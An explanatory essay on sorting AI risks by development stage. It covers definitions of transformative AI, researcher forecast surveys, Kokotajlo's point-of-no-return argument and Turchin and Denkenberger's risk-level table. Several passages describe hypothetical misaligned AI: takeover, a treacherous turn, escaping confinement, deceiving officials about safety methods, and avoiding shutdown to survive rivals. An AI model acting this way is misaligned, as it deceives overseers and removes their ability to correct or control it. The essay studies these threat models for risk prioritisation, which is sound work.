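# Sorting AI risks by stage when AI development has several transformation points

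## What does it mean to sort AI risks by stage?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause many different harms, and there is no reason to expect them all at once. Researchers, funders and governments therefore often sort the risks by stage, placing each in a period of AI's development. They define these periods by date or by a turning point. A common turning point is the arrival of transformative AI, which is roughly AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Each risk then falls before, during or after that arrival.

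Three well-known dangers show how the scheme works. Terrorists might use an AI system to help make a deadly pathogen. This danger usually goes in the "before" stage, since the AI need only be good at some parts of biology. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* names bioweapons and cyberattacks as near-term concerns, partly because they can do so much damage and the barriers to their spread are falling. Firms might also replace workers with AI faster than the workers can find other work, causing mass unemployment. This goes in the "during" stage, because replacing workers is much of what the transformation would consist of. Finally, AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended might take control from people. This goes late, because in the scenarios that the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) set out, the system that takes over is a misaligned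 transformative AI, so the takeover cannot happen before transformative AI exists.

This sorting can change with the definition of transformative AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on scenarios for AI policy, lists both mass unemployment and an engineered virus that kills nearly everyone among the ways AI could transform society without surpassing people in every area. On that reading, the virus is one of the things that would make AI transformative, rather than a risk that comes before transformative AI.

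### Dates, capabilities and impacts

Sorting risks by stage is hard partly because a "stage" can mean a period of time, a level of AI capability or a level of social change. "By 2035" refers to a date, "once an AI can do a virologist's job" to capability, and "once half of today's workers have lost their jobs" to social change. These would describe the same period only if everyone knew when each capability would arrive and society changed as soon as it did.

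In practice, society changes some time after a system is trained. Developers first test the system, release it to a limited group, and then release it more widely. Companies then build products on it and get people to use them. Convergence Analysis makes this point but adds that the lag may be short. People have been adopting new technologies faster and faster, and if the system is an agent with general, human-level abilities, the speed of change may depend more on the agent's own goals and capabilities than on anyone's decision to adopt it.

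Old technology can also stay in use long after its period. Seth Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) gives the example of the B-52H, an American bomber built in the 1960s that the United States plans to keep flying through the 2050s. Some US nuclear weapon systems still ran on 8-inch floppy disks of 1970s design in 2016, so a bomber could easily be carrying the AI of 2020 thirty years later. If that software caused an accident in 2050, the event would be late but its cause would be early. By the earliest estimate Baum gathered from surveys of AI researchers, human-level AI might arrive within 25 years, well before the bomber retired.

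### Definitions of transformative AI

Much of the literature takes its definition from Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which an AI could pass in any of three ways:

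- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half of world wages, for about what people cost.
- It could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

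Karnofsky thinks an AI that met the detailed test would probably meet the rough one, but meeting either test doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Nobody could apply the tests for science and for weapons with confidence until the transition was well under way, which makes it hard to use them to tell which stage we are in.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a more measurable definition in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. That would raise annual growth from about 2.8 percent to about 32 percent. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) puts Cotra's threshold at 20 to 30 percent a year, so the figure is approximate. Growth has risen tenfold before.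 On the historical estimates that Davidson cites, growth in world output first passed 0.3 percent a year around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

Cotra's growth measure leaves out some changes that Karnofsky's test could include. For example, a government that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove might change the course of history while the economy kept growing at 3 percent. For her forecast, Cotra used another marker, the time when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would meet the growth measure if people used copies of it everywhere. That could happen some time before the growth, if developers lack the data to train the model, or after it, if a collection of specialised systems produces the growth first.

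Transformative AI can also be defined by the share of human work it takes over. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define it as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work, though they note that researchers had reached no consensus on the threshold. In their survey of people attending three AI conferences in 2018, the median answers gave even odds that AI could do half of all paid human tasks within 10 years, and 99 percent of them within 50. (The questions asked what AI could feasibly do, not how many workers it would have replaced.) Economists tend to set the threshold near the top of that range. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, discuss systems that can automate essentially all work, and Growiec and Prettner require AI that outperforms people in every economically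 valuable task. Two people could therefore agree on when a given danger will arrive and how fast AI will improve, and still disagree about whether the danger comes before transformative AI or decades after it.

None of these definitions has settled what "transformative" means. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it was unclear what counts as "economically useful work" or as a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, later used an even looser phrase, AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". Open Philanthropy reports that most people who encounter its definition misunderstand it, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution". The think tank Centre for Future Generations reviewed the literature in *Beyond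 the AI Hype* and found the word applied to everything from modest reorganisation of industries, which AI is already causing, to a new industrial revolution. It also found that some authors grade the concept into levels.

Two related terms are defined by what an AI can do rather than by its effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be broader than either. A system that greatly sped up a few important sciences could qualify even if it couldn't do most of what people do. AGI also comes in degrees. Researchers at DeepMind, whose scale Convergence Analysis reproduces, call a general system "competent" when it outperforms at least half of skilled adults and "superhuman" when it outperforms everyone.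 They think rapid social change may begin at the competent level.

### Why people stage risks

The reasons for staging are mostly practical. People who want to reduce these risks have limited money and time, so they have to decide what to do first. In the Filan interview, Cotra explained how a funder's choices depend on when transformative AI is plausible. If it is plausible in 10 to 20 years, there is a fair chance that the funder already knows which institutions will build it and what kind of model they will train, so it can fund work aimed at those. If it is plausible only in 40 to 80 years, slower and broader projects look better, such as work with high school students or long efforts to influence political parties, and the funder would talk to people whose children might become AI researchers.

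A stage also implies how much time there is to prepare. Convergence Analysis writes that there is plenty of time for research if transformative AI is a century away, but that the situation may call for drastic action worldwide if it is two years away. Timing also matters in security policy, where contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race to build it.

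It can make sense to leave a distant danger to people who will face it at closer range, since they will know more about it and have better tools. The computer scientist Andrew Ng seems to have been making a similar point when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But a danger's distance isn't enough to show that it can wait. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni once used survey data to argue that superhuman AI was too far off to be an existential threat, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for the danger had never assumed that superintelligence was close. Whether a danger can wait depends on how long it takes to prevent. If it is 40 years away and prevention takes 40 years, the work needs to start now.

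### Near term, long term and the time between

That exchange belongs to an older argument, in which people sorted AI issues simply into near-term and long-term. Privacy, biased algorithms and self-driving car accidents were near-term, and AGI and superintelligence were long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the definitions in use and found that they ran together four separate dimensions:

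- capabilities: how advanced the AI in question is
- impacts: how far into the future its effects reach
- certainty: how well people understand the issue
- extremity: how large the harm could be

Some authors switched between dimensions within a single definition. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues as those society faces today, and long-term issues as those that arise only, or mainly, when AI is much more advanced. Many problems fit neither description well. For example, biased software already in use could leave inequalities that last for generations, so the problem involves present capabilities but distant impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such problems because neither label covered them.

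They also observed that certainty and extremity have little to do with time. These are better understood as reasons someone might choose to work on one problem over another. People can also confuse them with timing when they sort risks into before, during and after. For example, someone might put AI takeover in the last stage only because it is speculative and extreme, without a separate argument that it would come late.

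Baum instead argued for a medium term. Parson and three co-authors had already made a case for one in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), describing a neglected region in which AI greatly changes people and societies but remains mostly under human control. Baum identified six ways to separate the terms: by date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact or urgency. Baum's own definitions use feasibility for near-term AI, which already exists or has a clear path to being built, and capability for long-term AI, which has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is whatever lies between.

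Baum hoped that the middle period might interest both the "presentists", who want attention to go to existing AI, and the "futurists", who care most about radically more powerful systems. Autonomous weapons are the best example of an issue that could interest both. Baum judged that the AI of 2020 could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians but that medium-term AI might, which matters to anyone concerned with war today. Competition over such weapons could also contribute to a race towards human-level AI. Baum thought it equally possible that the middle period would be a "dead zone", too murky for presentists and too minor for futurists. After looking at governance institutions, collective action, companies and militaries, Baum found some support for the hopeful view, though in places the answer was unclear.

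When sorting risks by stage, the medium-term category is most useful for risks like mass unemployment. Baum notes that some authors class widespread job loss as long-term, even though narrow systems might cause a good deal of it, so a middle category suits it better. The weakness of near-, medium- and long-term labels is that their meaning depends on when they are used. Baum defined them in 2019 and 2020, and an issue that was medium-term then can become current within a few years. The label "before transformative AI" does not shift with the date in this way, though it may have other faults.

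A risk that comes early in the order can still be large. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts Baum's definitions and examines how AI can shift power between states, large companies and the public. An existential risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without necessarily causing one directly, and AI that already exists could be such a factor.

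### Before and after deployment

In some classifications of AI risk, "timing" refers to a point in a single system's life rather than a stage of AI development. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, labels each risk as pre-deployment, post-deployment or other. Deployment here means the release of a particular system into use. Every system that developers release goes through both phases, however capable it is.

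A biased hiring program in use today and a takeover decades from now by a deployed, far more advanced AI would both count as post-deployment risks. If the advanced AI attempted the takeover during training, the risk would be pre-deployment, no matter how far in the future it happened. The distinction helps a developer decide when to run a safety test, but it doesn't help a government decide which danger to prepare for first.

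## What goes wrong when one threshold divides the stages?

To place a risk before or after transformative AI, people need to know roughly when transformative AI will arrive and which side of it the risk falls on. Both are hard to judge, because the date can move by decades when the definition changes, and people could lose control of AI long before or after the threshold.

### The date depends on the definition

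The best-known evidence comes from an October 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). They emailed researchers who had published the year before at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent, and was the largest of AI researchers at the time.

The researchers asked in two ways when AI would outperform people at everything. One version asked about "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both versions asked about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve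 to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2047 for all tasks, but not until 2116 for all occupations.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they suggest some possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through examples may have made them more cautious. Some may also have thought of physical work when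 they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or considered adoption despite the instructions.

The answers depended on how the question was asked, even when the definition stayed the same. The researchers gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations is therefore better read as a measure of how much wording can change a forecast than as the time between two events.

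The gap has appeared every time researchers have run the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 round, in which respondents forecast that full automation was 122 years away. The research group AI Impacts conducted the latest round, with 1,580 respondents, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

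| Survey taken | Even odds of doing every task | Even odds of doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest, and even the newest ones may be too late. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks it probably undersampled researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues. More generally, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected less progress than occurred.

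More recent forecasts are no closer together. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 about a commercial AI system that could beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave even odds of it happening by 2050. This definition should be easier to meet than "every task" because it leaves out physical work, yet the date is eight years later than the 2042 in the table.

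Other groups expect much earlier dates. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, describes a survey in which the median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. In the same organisation's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Different people answered each question, so differences in definition can explain only part of the spread.

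The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee isolates the effect of the definition better, because its questions differed mainly in the percentage of paid human tasks that AI could do. The median estimate of when AI would have an even chance of reaching 90 percent was 25 years away, compared with 50 years for 99 percent.

The same danger can therefore fall before or after the threshold, depending on how "transformative" is defined. Suppose someone expects AI surveillance to make a dictatorship permanent around 2060. On the 2023 dates, that would be 13 years after transformative AI if "transformative" means doing every task, but 56 years before it if the word means automating every occupation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find the same problem with AGI, which they call a family of related concepts. A computer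 scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because one is forecasting a capability and the other a change in society.

### The point of no return

Agreeing on a definition would fix this first problem, but the agreed threshold could still be in the wrong place. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, argues that definitions based on economic growth, such as Cotra's, have this fault. He says that people trying to reduce the risk should care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their power to make AI safer. It might come when an AI with the wrong goals launches an open attack. Kokotajlo thinks it would probably come earlier, perhaps when developers deploy the system or finish training it, or even years before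 that, if weaker systems have already made a bad outcome likely. He thinks people would probably lose their influence gradually rather than on a single day.

His argument starts from the fact that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities. Each needs certain capabilities, and each follows them after some delay:

- date of faster growth = arrival of the capabilities that raise growth + time to deploy them
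- date of the point of no return = arrival of the capabilities that cause it + time for them to take effect

The two dates will be close only if the capabilities arrive together and the delays are similar, or if the differences happen to cancel out. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects this. That seems right, and it is enough to make growth an unreliable marker, though it doesn't show which date comes first.

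Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could easily come before world output grows noticeably faster than usual, which he defines as 9 percent a year or more. He lists ways this might happen, the simplest of which is a fast takeoff. If all the important skills are closely related, AI might go from doing nothing important to doing everything well in a short time, and growth would pick up only after people had lost control.

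The skills needed for politics or war might instead arrive before those needed to speed up a whole economy. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace office workers, but it could still give a political faction its power. Economic change also needs new products, factories and supply chains, while conquest can be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

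An AI might not need to conquer anything if it can neutralise the people who would have stopped it, for example by persuading officials that a faulty safety method had worked. Many respected people would probably be saying so already, so the AI would only have to support them. In other scenarios, people do most of the damage, using AI as a tool. Rival superpowers might hoard their best systems, so that the technology never reaches the wider economy. Persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that people can't agree on safety measures. AI research tools might improve so fast that dangerous systems exist before anyone has put the useful ones to work.

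These scenarios are plausible, but Kokotajlo was collecting ways the point of no return could come first and did not make a matching list for growth. Having many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen, but we can't tell from the list whether the total chance is 20 percent or 80 percent. Kokotajlo calls the arguments inconclusive and accepts that growth could come first, though he wrote in a later review of the essay that it probably won't.

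One objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. In a second version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo replies that raising growth means automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent, and that by then AI may well be able to do enough to cause at least one point of no return. This reply works only if the dangerous tasks are among the first 30 percent to be automated, because if they are among the hardest, growth would give some warning.

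### What history shows about growth

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. It was unclear in 1000 which cultures, if any, would dominate the world, but by 1700 it was fairly clear, and people elsewhere could do much less about it.

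A commenter objected that growth was already speeding up by 1700. In the estimates the commenter used, Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. At modern speeds, this would be like American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with the upheaval becoming obvious during the second doubling. Kokotajlo replied that he had picked 1700 because the change was first becoming visible then, and that the point of no return had passed earlier. But he came away thinking that the example was weaker evidence of a gap between the two events than he had believed.

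Other evidence supports the weaker claim that growth lags behind technology. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer. These technologies raise output in the long run, but adopting them requires costly restructuring, so they may reduce output and employment at first. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. They warn against expecting the same delay with AI, because software spreads almost instantly and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

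Forecasters also expect a wide gap between AI capability and economic growth. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey of economists, AI experts, professional forecasters and the public, in which only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4 percent a year if AI progressed rapidly. Under a similar assumption, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10 percent in 2050.

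Cotra's threshold for transformative AI is 20 to 30 percent growth. If these forecasters are right, AI could become extremely capable and the world might still not reach that threshold for decades, or ever. Every AI disaster in that time would count as coming before transformative AI. The forecasters may be wrong about growth, as many were about AI progress, but a staging scheme shouldn't depend on whether they are right.

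### Christiano's doubling test

People also use economic growth to judge how fast the transition will be. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. A slow takeoff would therefore include several years of extraordinary growth before growth accelerated further.

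Kokotajlo objects that the test doesn't track what people want to know about takeoff. He lists five things that matter in the period leading up to the first major point of no return:

- whether smaller failures give warning
- whether AI systems differ from one another
- how worried people are
- whether many projects share the lead
- how strange and fast-changing the world has become

He thinks these probably correlate only loosely with Christiano's test, and he gives two examples of how they could diverge.

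In one scenario, companies take years to deploy new technology, but weaker AI is already making a lot of money, there have been plenty of warnings, and everyone is alarmed. An AI then neutralises its opponents before the earlier inventions have had much effect on the economy. When growth speeds up, it jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent. The test would class this as a fast takeoff, even though people had years of warning.

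In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon convinces officials that their safeguards are good enough, and the point of no return passes. Because the AI is expensive and still under some restrictions, the economy speeds up gradually enough to meet the test for a slow takeoff.

The test does have the advantage that anyone can check it against published figures. Kokotajlo replies that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one, and he accepts the market value of leading AI projects as a significantly better proxy than world output. The test is also hard to use as a warning, because nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until it has happened.

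Kokotajlo reports that Christiano read the argument and still expected growth to come first. Christiano thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past technologies, so companies could deploy one generation and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one arrived. This is the best reply to the historical evidence because it explains why AI might not repeat the long delay seen with electricity. It has little force if a government hoards the technology or if the first dangerous systems are too expensive to sell.

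The two now sound closer to agreement, at least about the near future. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Six months is too short for a four-year doubling of output. Christiano was describing a possibility that most people, even in AI safety, think is further off, and such a disaster might not be a point of no return. So Christiano wasn't retracting the test, but the test would give no warning of the danger described.

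### One sequence, two sets of labels

A timeline with invented dates shows how these problems affect the labels. In this example, specialised systems push economic growth past a threshold of 30 percent a year before any AI reaches the capability threshold of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Year | Event | Stage by growth | Stage by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen | Before | Before |
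| 2035 | World output starts growing by 30 percent a year | Transformation begins | Before |
| 2037 | Mass unemployment | During | Before |
| 2040 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply | During | Transformation begins |
| 2041 | AI takes control from people | During | During |

Mass unemployment happens in 2037 under both definitions, but it falls in the "during" stage under the growth definition and the "before" stage under the capability definition. A funder who leaves everything after the "before" stage to later generations would therefore work on unemployment only under the capability definition.

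If growth comes last, as Kokotajlo expects, the labels are wrong in the other direction. Suppose AI can do every task in 2035, takes control in 2036 and speeds up the economy in 2040. The takeover then happens during the transformation as defined by capability, but before the transformation as defined by growth. Someone who used the growth definition and assumed that takeover belonged in the last stage would be waiting for an economic speedup that came four years after the takeover.

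### The case for a single threshold

The main advantage of a single threshold is that it is easy to explain. *AI Policy Tuesday*, a weekly series of talks, could advertise one by asking whether AI's security risks will be worse before or after transformative AI. A newcomer can understand that question and perhaps disagree with the speaker about it without first learning five definitions. A scheme with many thresholds would be more accurate, but fewer people would use it.

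A single threshold also loses little if all the important changes come within months of each other, because a poor choice of threshold would then misplace a risk by only a few months. That hardly matters to someone planning a ten-year research programme. Such a fast sequence is more plausible than it was. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected a much slower sequence. Their median answer gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years.

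Even if Cotra's evidence holds up, it is about capabilities, and the economy might still take years to catch up. The defence therefore supports a threshold based on capability better than one based on growth. It is also strongest if everything arrives within months, which is when sorting risks by stage is least useful. Nobody would have time during one stage to prepare for the next, so work on all the risks would have to start beforehand.

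## How have researchers divided AI development into more than two stages?

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that society may go through several transformations rather than one if AI keeps improving after it reaches human level. They work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies building the most advanced AI systems. Other researchers had already divided AI development into levels. One scheme grades AI's power to act in the world, another grades how much AI changes society, and a third grades how AI's abilities compare with people's.

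### Levels of AI power

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, tried to list every way in which AI could cause human extinction or the end of civilisation. They sorted the scenarios into a table, with rows for the AI's level of power and columns for who or what causes the catastrophe. AI grows more powerful over time, so the level gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare. The cause shows who has to change their behaviour, which might be scientists, governments, society as a whole or the AI itself.

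Turchin and Denkenberger divide AI development into three main levels. Narrow AI is good at particular tasks but can't improve itself. Young AI is slightly more capable than people, has begun to improve itself and has to fight for its survival. Mature AI has already taken over the world. These levels divide into eight sub-stages, and the table below gives one of their examples for each sub-stage.

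| Level | Sub-stage | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Systems of 2018 | An accident in critical infrastructure | Human error |
| Narrow | "Robotic brains" that run drones, cars and home robots | Swarms of small armed drones | Malicious people |
| Young | Human-level AI | Robots replace people | Interaction of many agents |
| Young | Treacherous turn, when an AI rebels against its creators | The AI kills people to dominate the world | Misaligned AI |
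| Young | Jailed AI, which has rebelled but not escaped | The AI causes a catastrophe in order to get out | Misaligned AI |
| Young | Hidden AI, which has escaped but can't yet take over | The AI uses human bodies as raw material | Misaligned AI |
| Mature | Singleton, a single AI that rules the Earth | An AI told to maximise smiles fills the universe with pictures of them | AI with a badly specified goal |
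| Mature | Galactic AI | An alien AI attacks | Interaction of many agents |

Other columns cover people who risk everyone's safety for their own profit, AI that does harm without having goals, and catastrophes that happen because AI is absent. Turchin and Denkenberger think superintelligence offers the best chance of controlling dangerous biotechnology, so delaying it by several decades would make that danger worse.

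They thought other researchers had neglected narrow AI, and they describe many ways it could cause a catastrophe. Some are sudden. A computer virus that uses some AI might adapt itself to many kinds of machine and trick people into installing it. An AI that advises on nuclear strategy might choose a dangerous plan, and there might be nobody able to overrule it the way the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov overruled a false alarm in 1983. Other scenarios are slow. An automated economy might gradually stop needing people, or AI-made entertainment might become so addictive that few people have children. A government might also use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals and set up a worldwide dictatorship.

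Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that a virus confined to one sector could cause extinction. They think it would take many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost everything, and that antivirus companies might keep up if the threat grew gradually. But they expect such an attack to do more damage the later it comes, because there will be more robots and connected machines to take over. A danger that first appears at the narrow level can therefore do the most damage much later.

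### Do different catastrophes dominate at each level?

Turchin and Denkenberger say that the risks differ by level of AI. In their table, human error appears only in the rows for narrow AI, and misaligned AI appears only in the rows for young and mature AI. Malicious people appear at all three levels, but they use narrow AI as a weapon at first and later have an AI that shares their goals. However, Turchin and Denkenberger filled in the table by collecting scenarios and left the probabilities to future work. About two-thirds of the cells are empty. The table shows which catastrophes people have imagined at each level, and these may not be the most likely ones.

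A better argument for separating the levels is that they call for different precautions. Making an AI obey its user does nothing to stop a user who is a terrorist. While an AI is young and under threat, its final goal may hardly affect how it behaves. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips and one whose goal was to help people would both need to get resources and avoid being switched off or beaten by a rival, so Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to act in almost the same way at first. After a takeover, the goal matters a great deal because the AI has the time and power to pursue it.

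They also claim that the danger peaks between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power. They base this partly on an estimate of how quickly competitors would appear. They guess that about 100 teams are trying to build AGI, and that all will succeed within two years of each other, at evenly spaced times, so a new AI would appear about every seven days. The first one would have little time to hide or to find a subtle plan, and it might use simple, violent methods to stop the others.

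The seven-day estimate depends heavily on the guesses behind it. Turchin and Denkenberger thought only about ten of the teams were main players, and counting only those makes the gap 73 days. They think a week may be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive lead, but ten weeks might be enough. The general point that an AI has a reason to act early if it expects rivals soon is more secure than the estimate.

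Their case for a later decline in risk is weaker. They argue that a mature AI is unlikely to stop working and bring down everything it runs at once. But the mature rows also contain the AI that turns everything into paperclips, which might kill everyone after it takes over. The claim makes more sense if it is about the point of no return, which could pass well before most of the deaths.

### Checking the 2018 table

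Turchin and Denkenberger based their dates on the survey of AI researchers published in 2017. They put robotic brains as early as 2024, an even chance of human-level AI at 2061, and the singleton at 2100. They expected self-improvement to begin when AI was near human level.

If Genewein and colleagues are right, self-improvement began about 35 years before the table's date, and before human-level AI. They write that AI has just started to automate AI research and is plausibly already making better training data for its successors. People still do much of the work, but Turchin and Denkenberger expected human creators to help with the earliest self-improvement too. Genewein and colleagues also judge that current models aren't general enough to count as human-level.

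The table was more accurate about computer security. Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that narrow AI might become superhuman at finding software vulnerabilities. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has now found nearly a thousand in the core of Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. The danger came early, as the table implies, but from frontier AI, which is much broader than the narrow programs Turchin and Denkenberger had in mind. The most advanced models now fit partly in the table's rows for narrow AI and partly in its rows for young AI.

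The "jailed" stage also fits actual AI development poorly, because it assumes that developers keep an AI confined until it is powerful enough to rebel. Companies have instead sold access to one generation of models while training the next, so there may be no clear moment of escape. Turchin and Denkenberger allow that an AI might skip some sub-stages, and nothing in the mature rows has happened yet, so the broad order of the table could still be right. But the table wrongly assumes that AI's power is a single quantity, so that an AI good enough to start improving itself would also be about as good as people at everything else.

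### Levels of social change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone graded the effects of AI instead. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, they looked at how earlier technologies had changed society and drew out three criteria:

- **Irreversibility:** no motivated group could undo the change with the will, knowledge and resources available once it has happened.
- **Breadth:** how many different aspects of life and society the change affects.
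- **Extremity:** how large the change is relative to its period. The clearest sign is a sharp change in measures of human progress and well-being, such as health or income.

Every transformation has to be practically irreversible. Breadth and extremity then decide its level.

| Level | What it requires | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Irreversible change, mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
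| Transformative AI | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Change that is also extreme enough to radically alter measures of progress, or to reverse trends that had seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The names can mislead, because what most authors call transformative AI belongs to the top level here. The middle level covers AI that spreads through the whole economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought language models could reach the middle level within about a decade. For the top level, they had in mind systems that could together do most economically relevant tasks, or that could automate a large part of science.

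Warfare shows why the lowest level is useful. Nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers deal with each other, because the knowledge of how to build them can't be erased. Yet factories, schools and farms went on much as before, and the bomb did not directly lead to a broader transformation. Swarms of autonomous drones could have a similar effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think this could happen through wider use of AI that already existed when they wrote, without any technical advance. AI would then have transformed warfare but not teaching, for example, so no single date for transformative AI would be right for both.

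A narrowly transformative technology, which changes only one sector, can still put everyone in danger. A nuclear war would affect more than the military sector, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that autonomous weapons could have much wider effects if they led to a war between great powers. The levels therefore rank technologies by how much they change society in normal use, not by how much harm they could do. The hydrogen bomb ranks below the car, for example, even though it is more dangerous.

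The irreversibility criterion also has some odd results. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and is now nearly impossible to replace. It seems to count as a narrow transformation of typing, because the lowest level has no minimum for importance. They exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems, though it could last for generations, because they consider society's progress against such bias a sign that it is reversible to a significant degree. They also suggest that radically transformative AI might undo inequalities left by colonialism, which had long seemed permanent. Whether a change is irreversible can therefore depend on later inventions.

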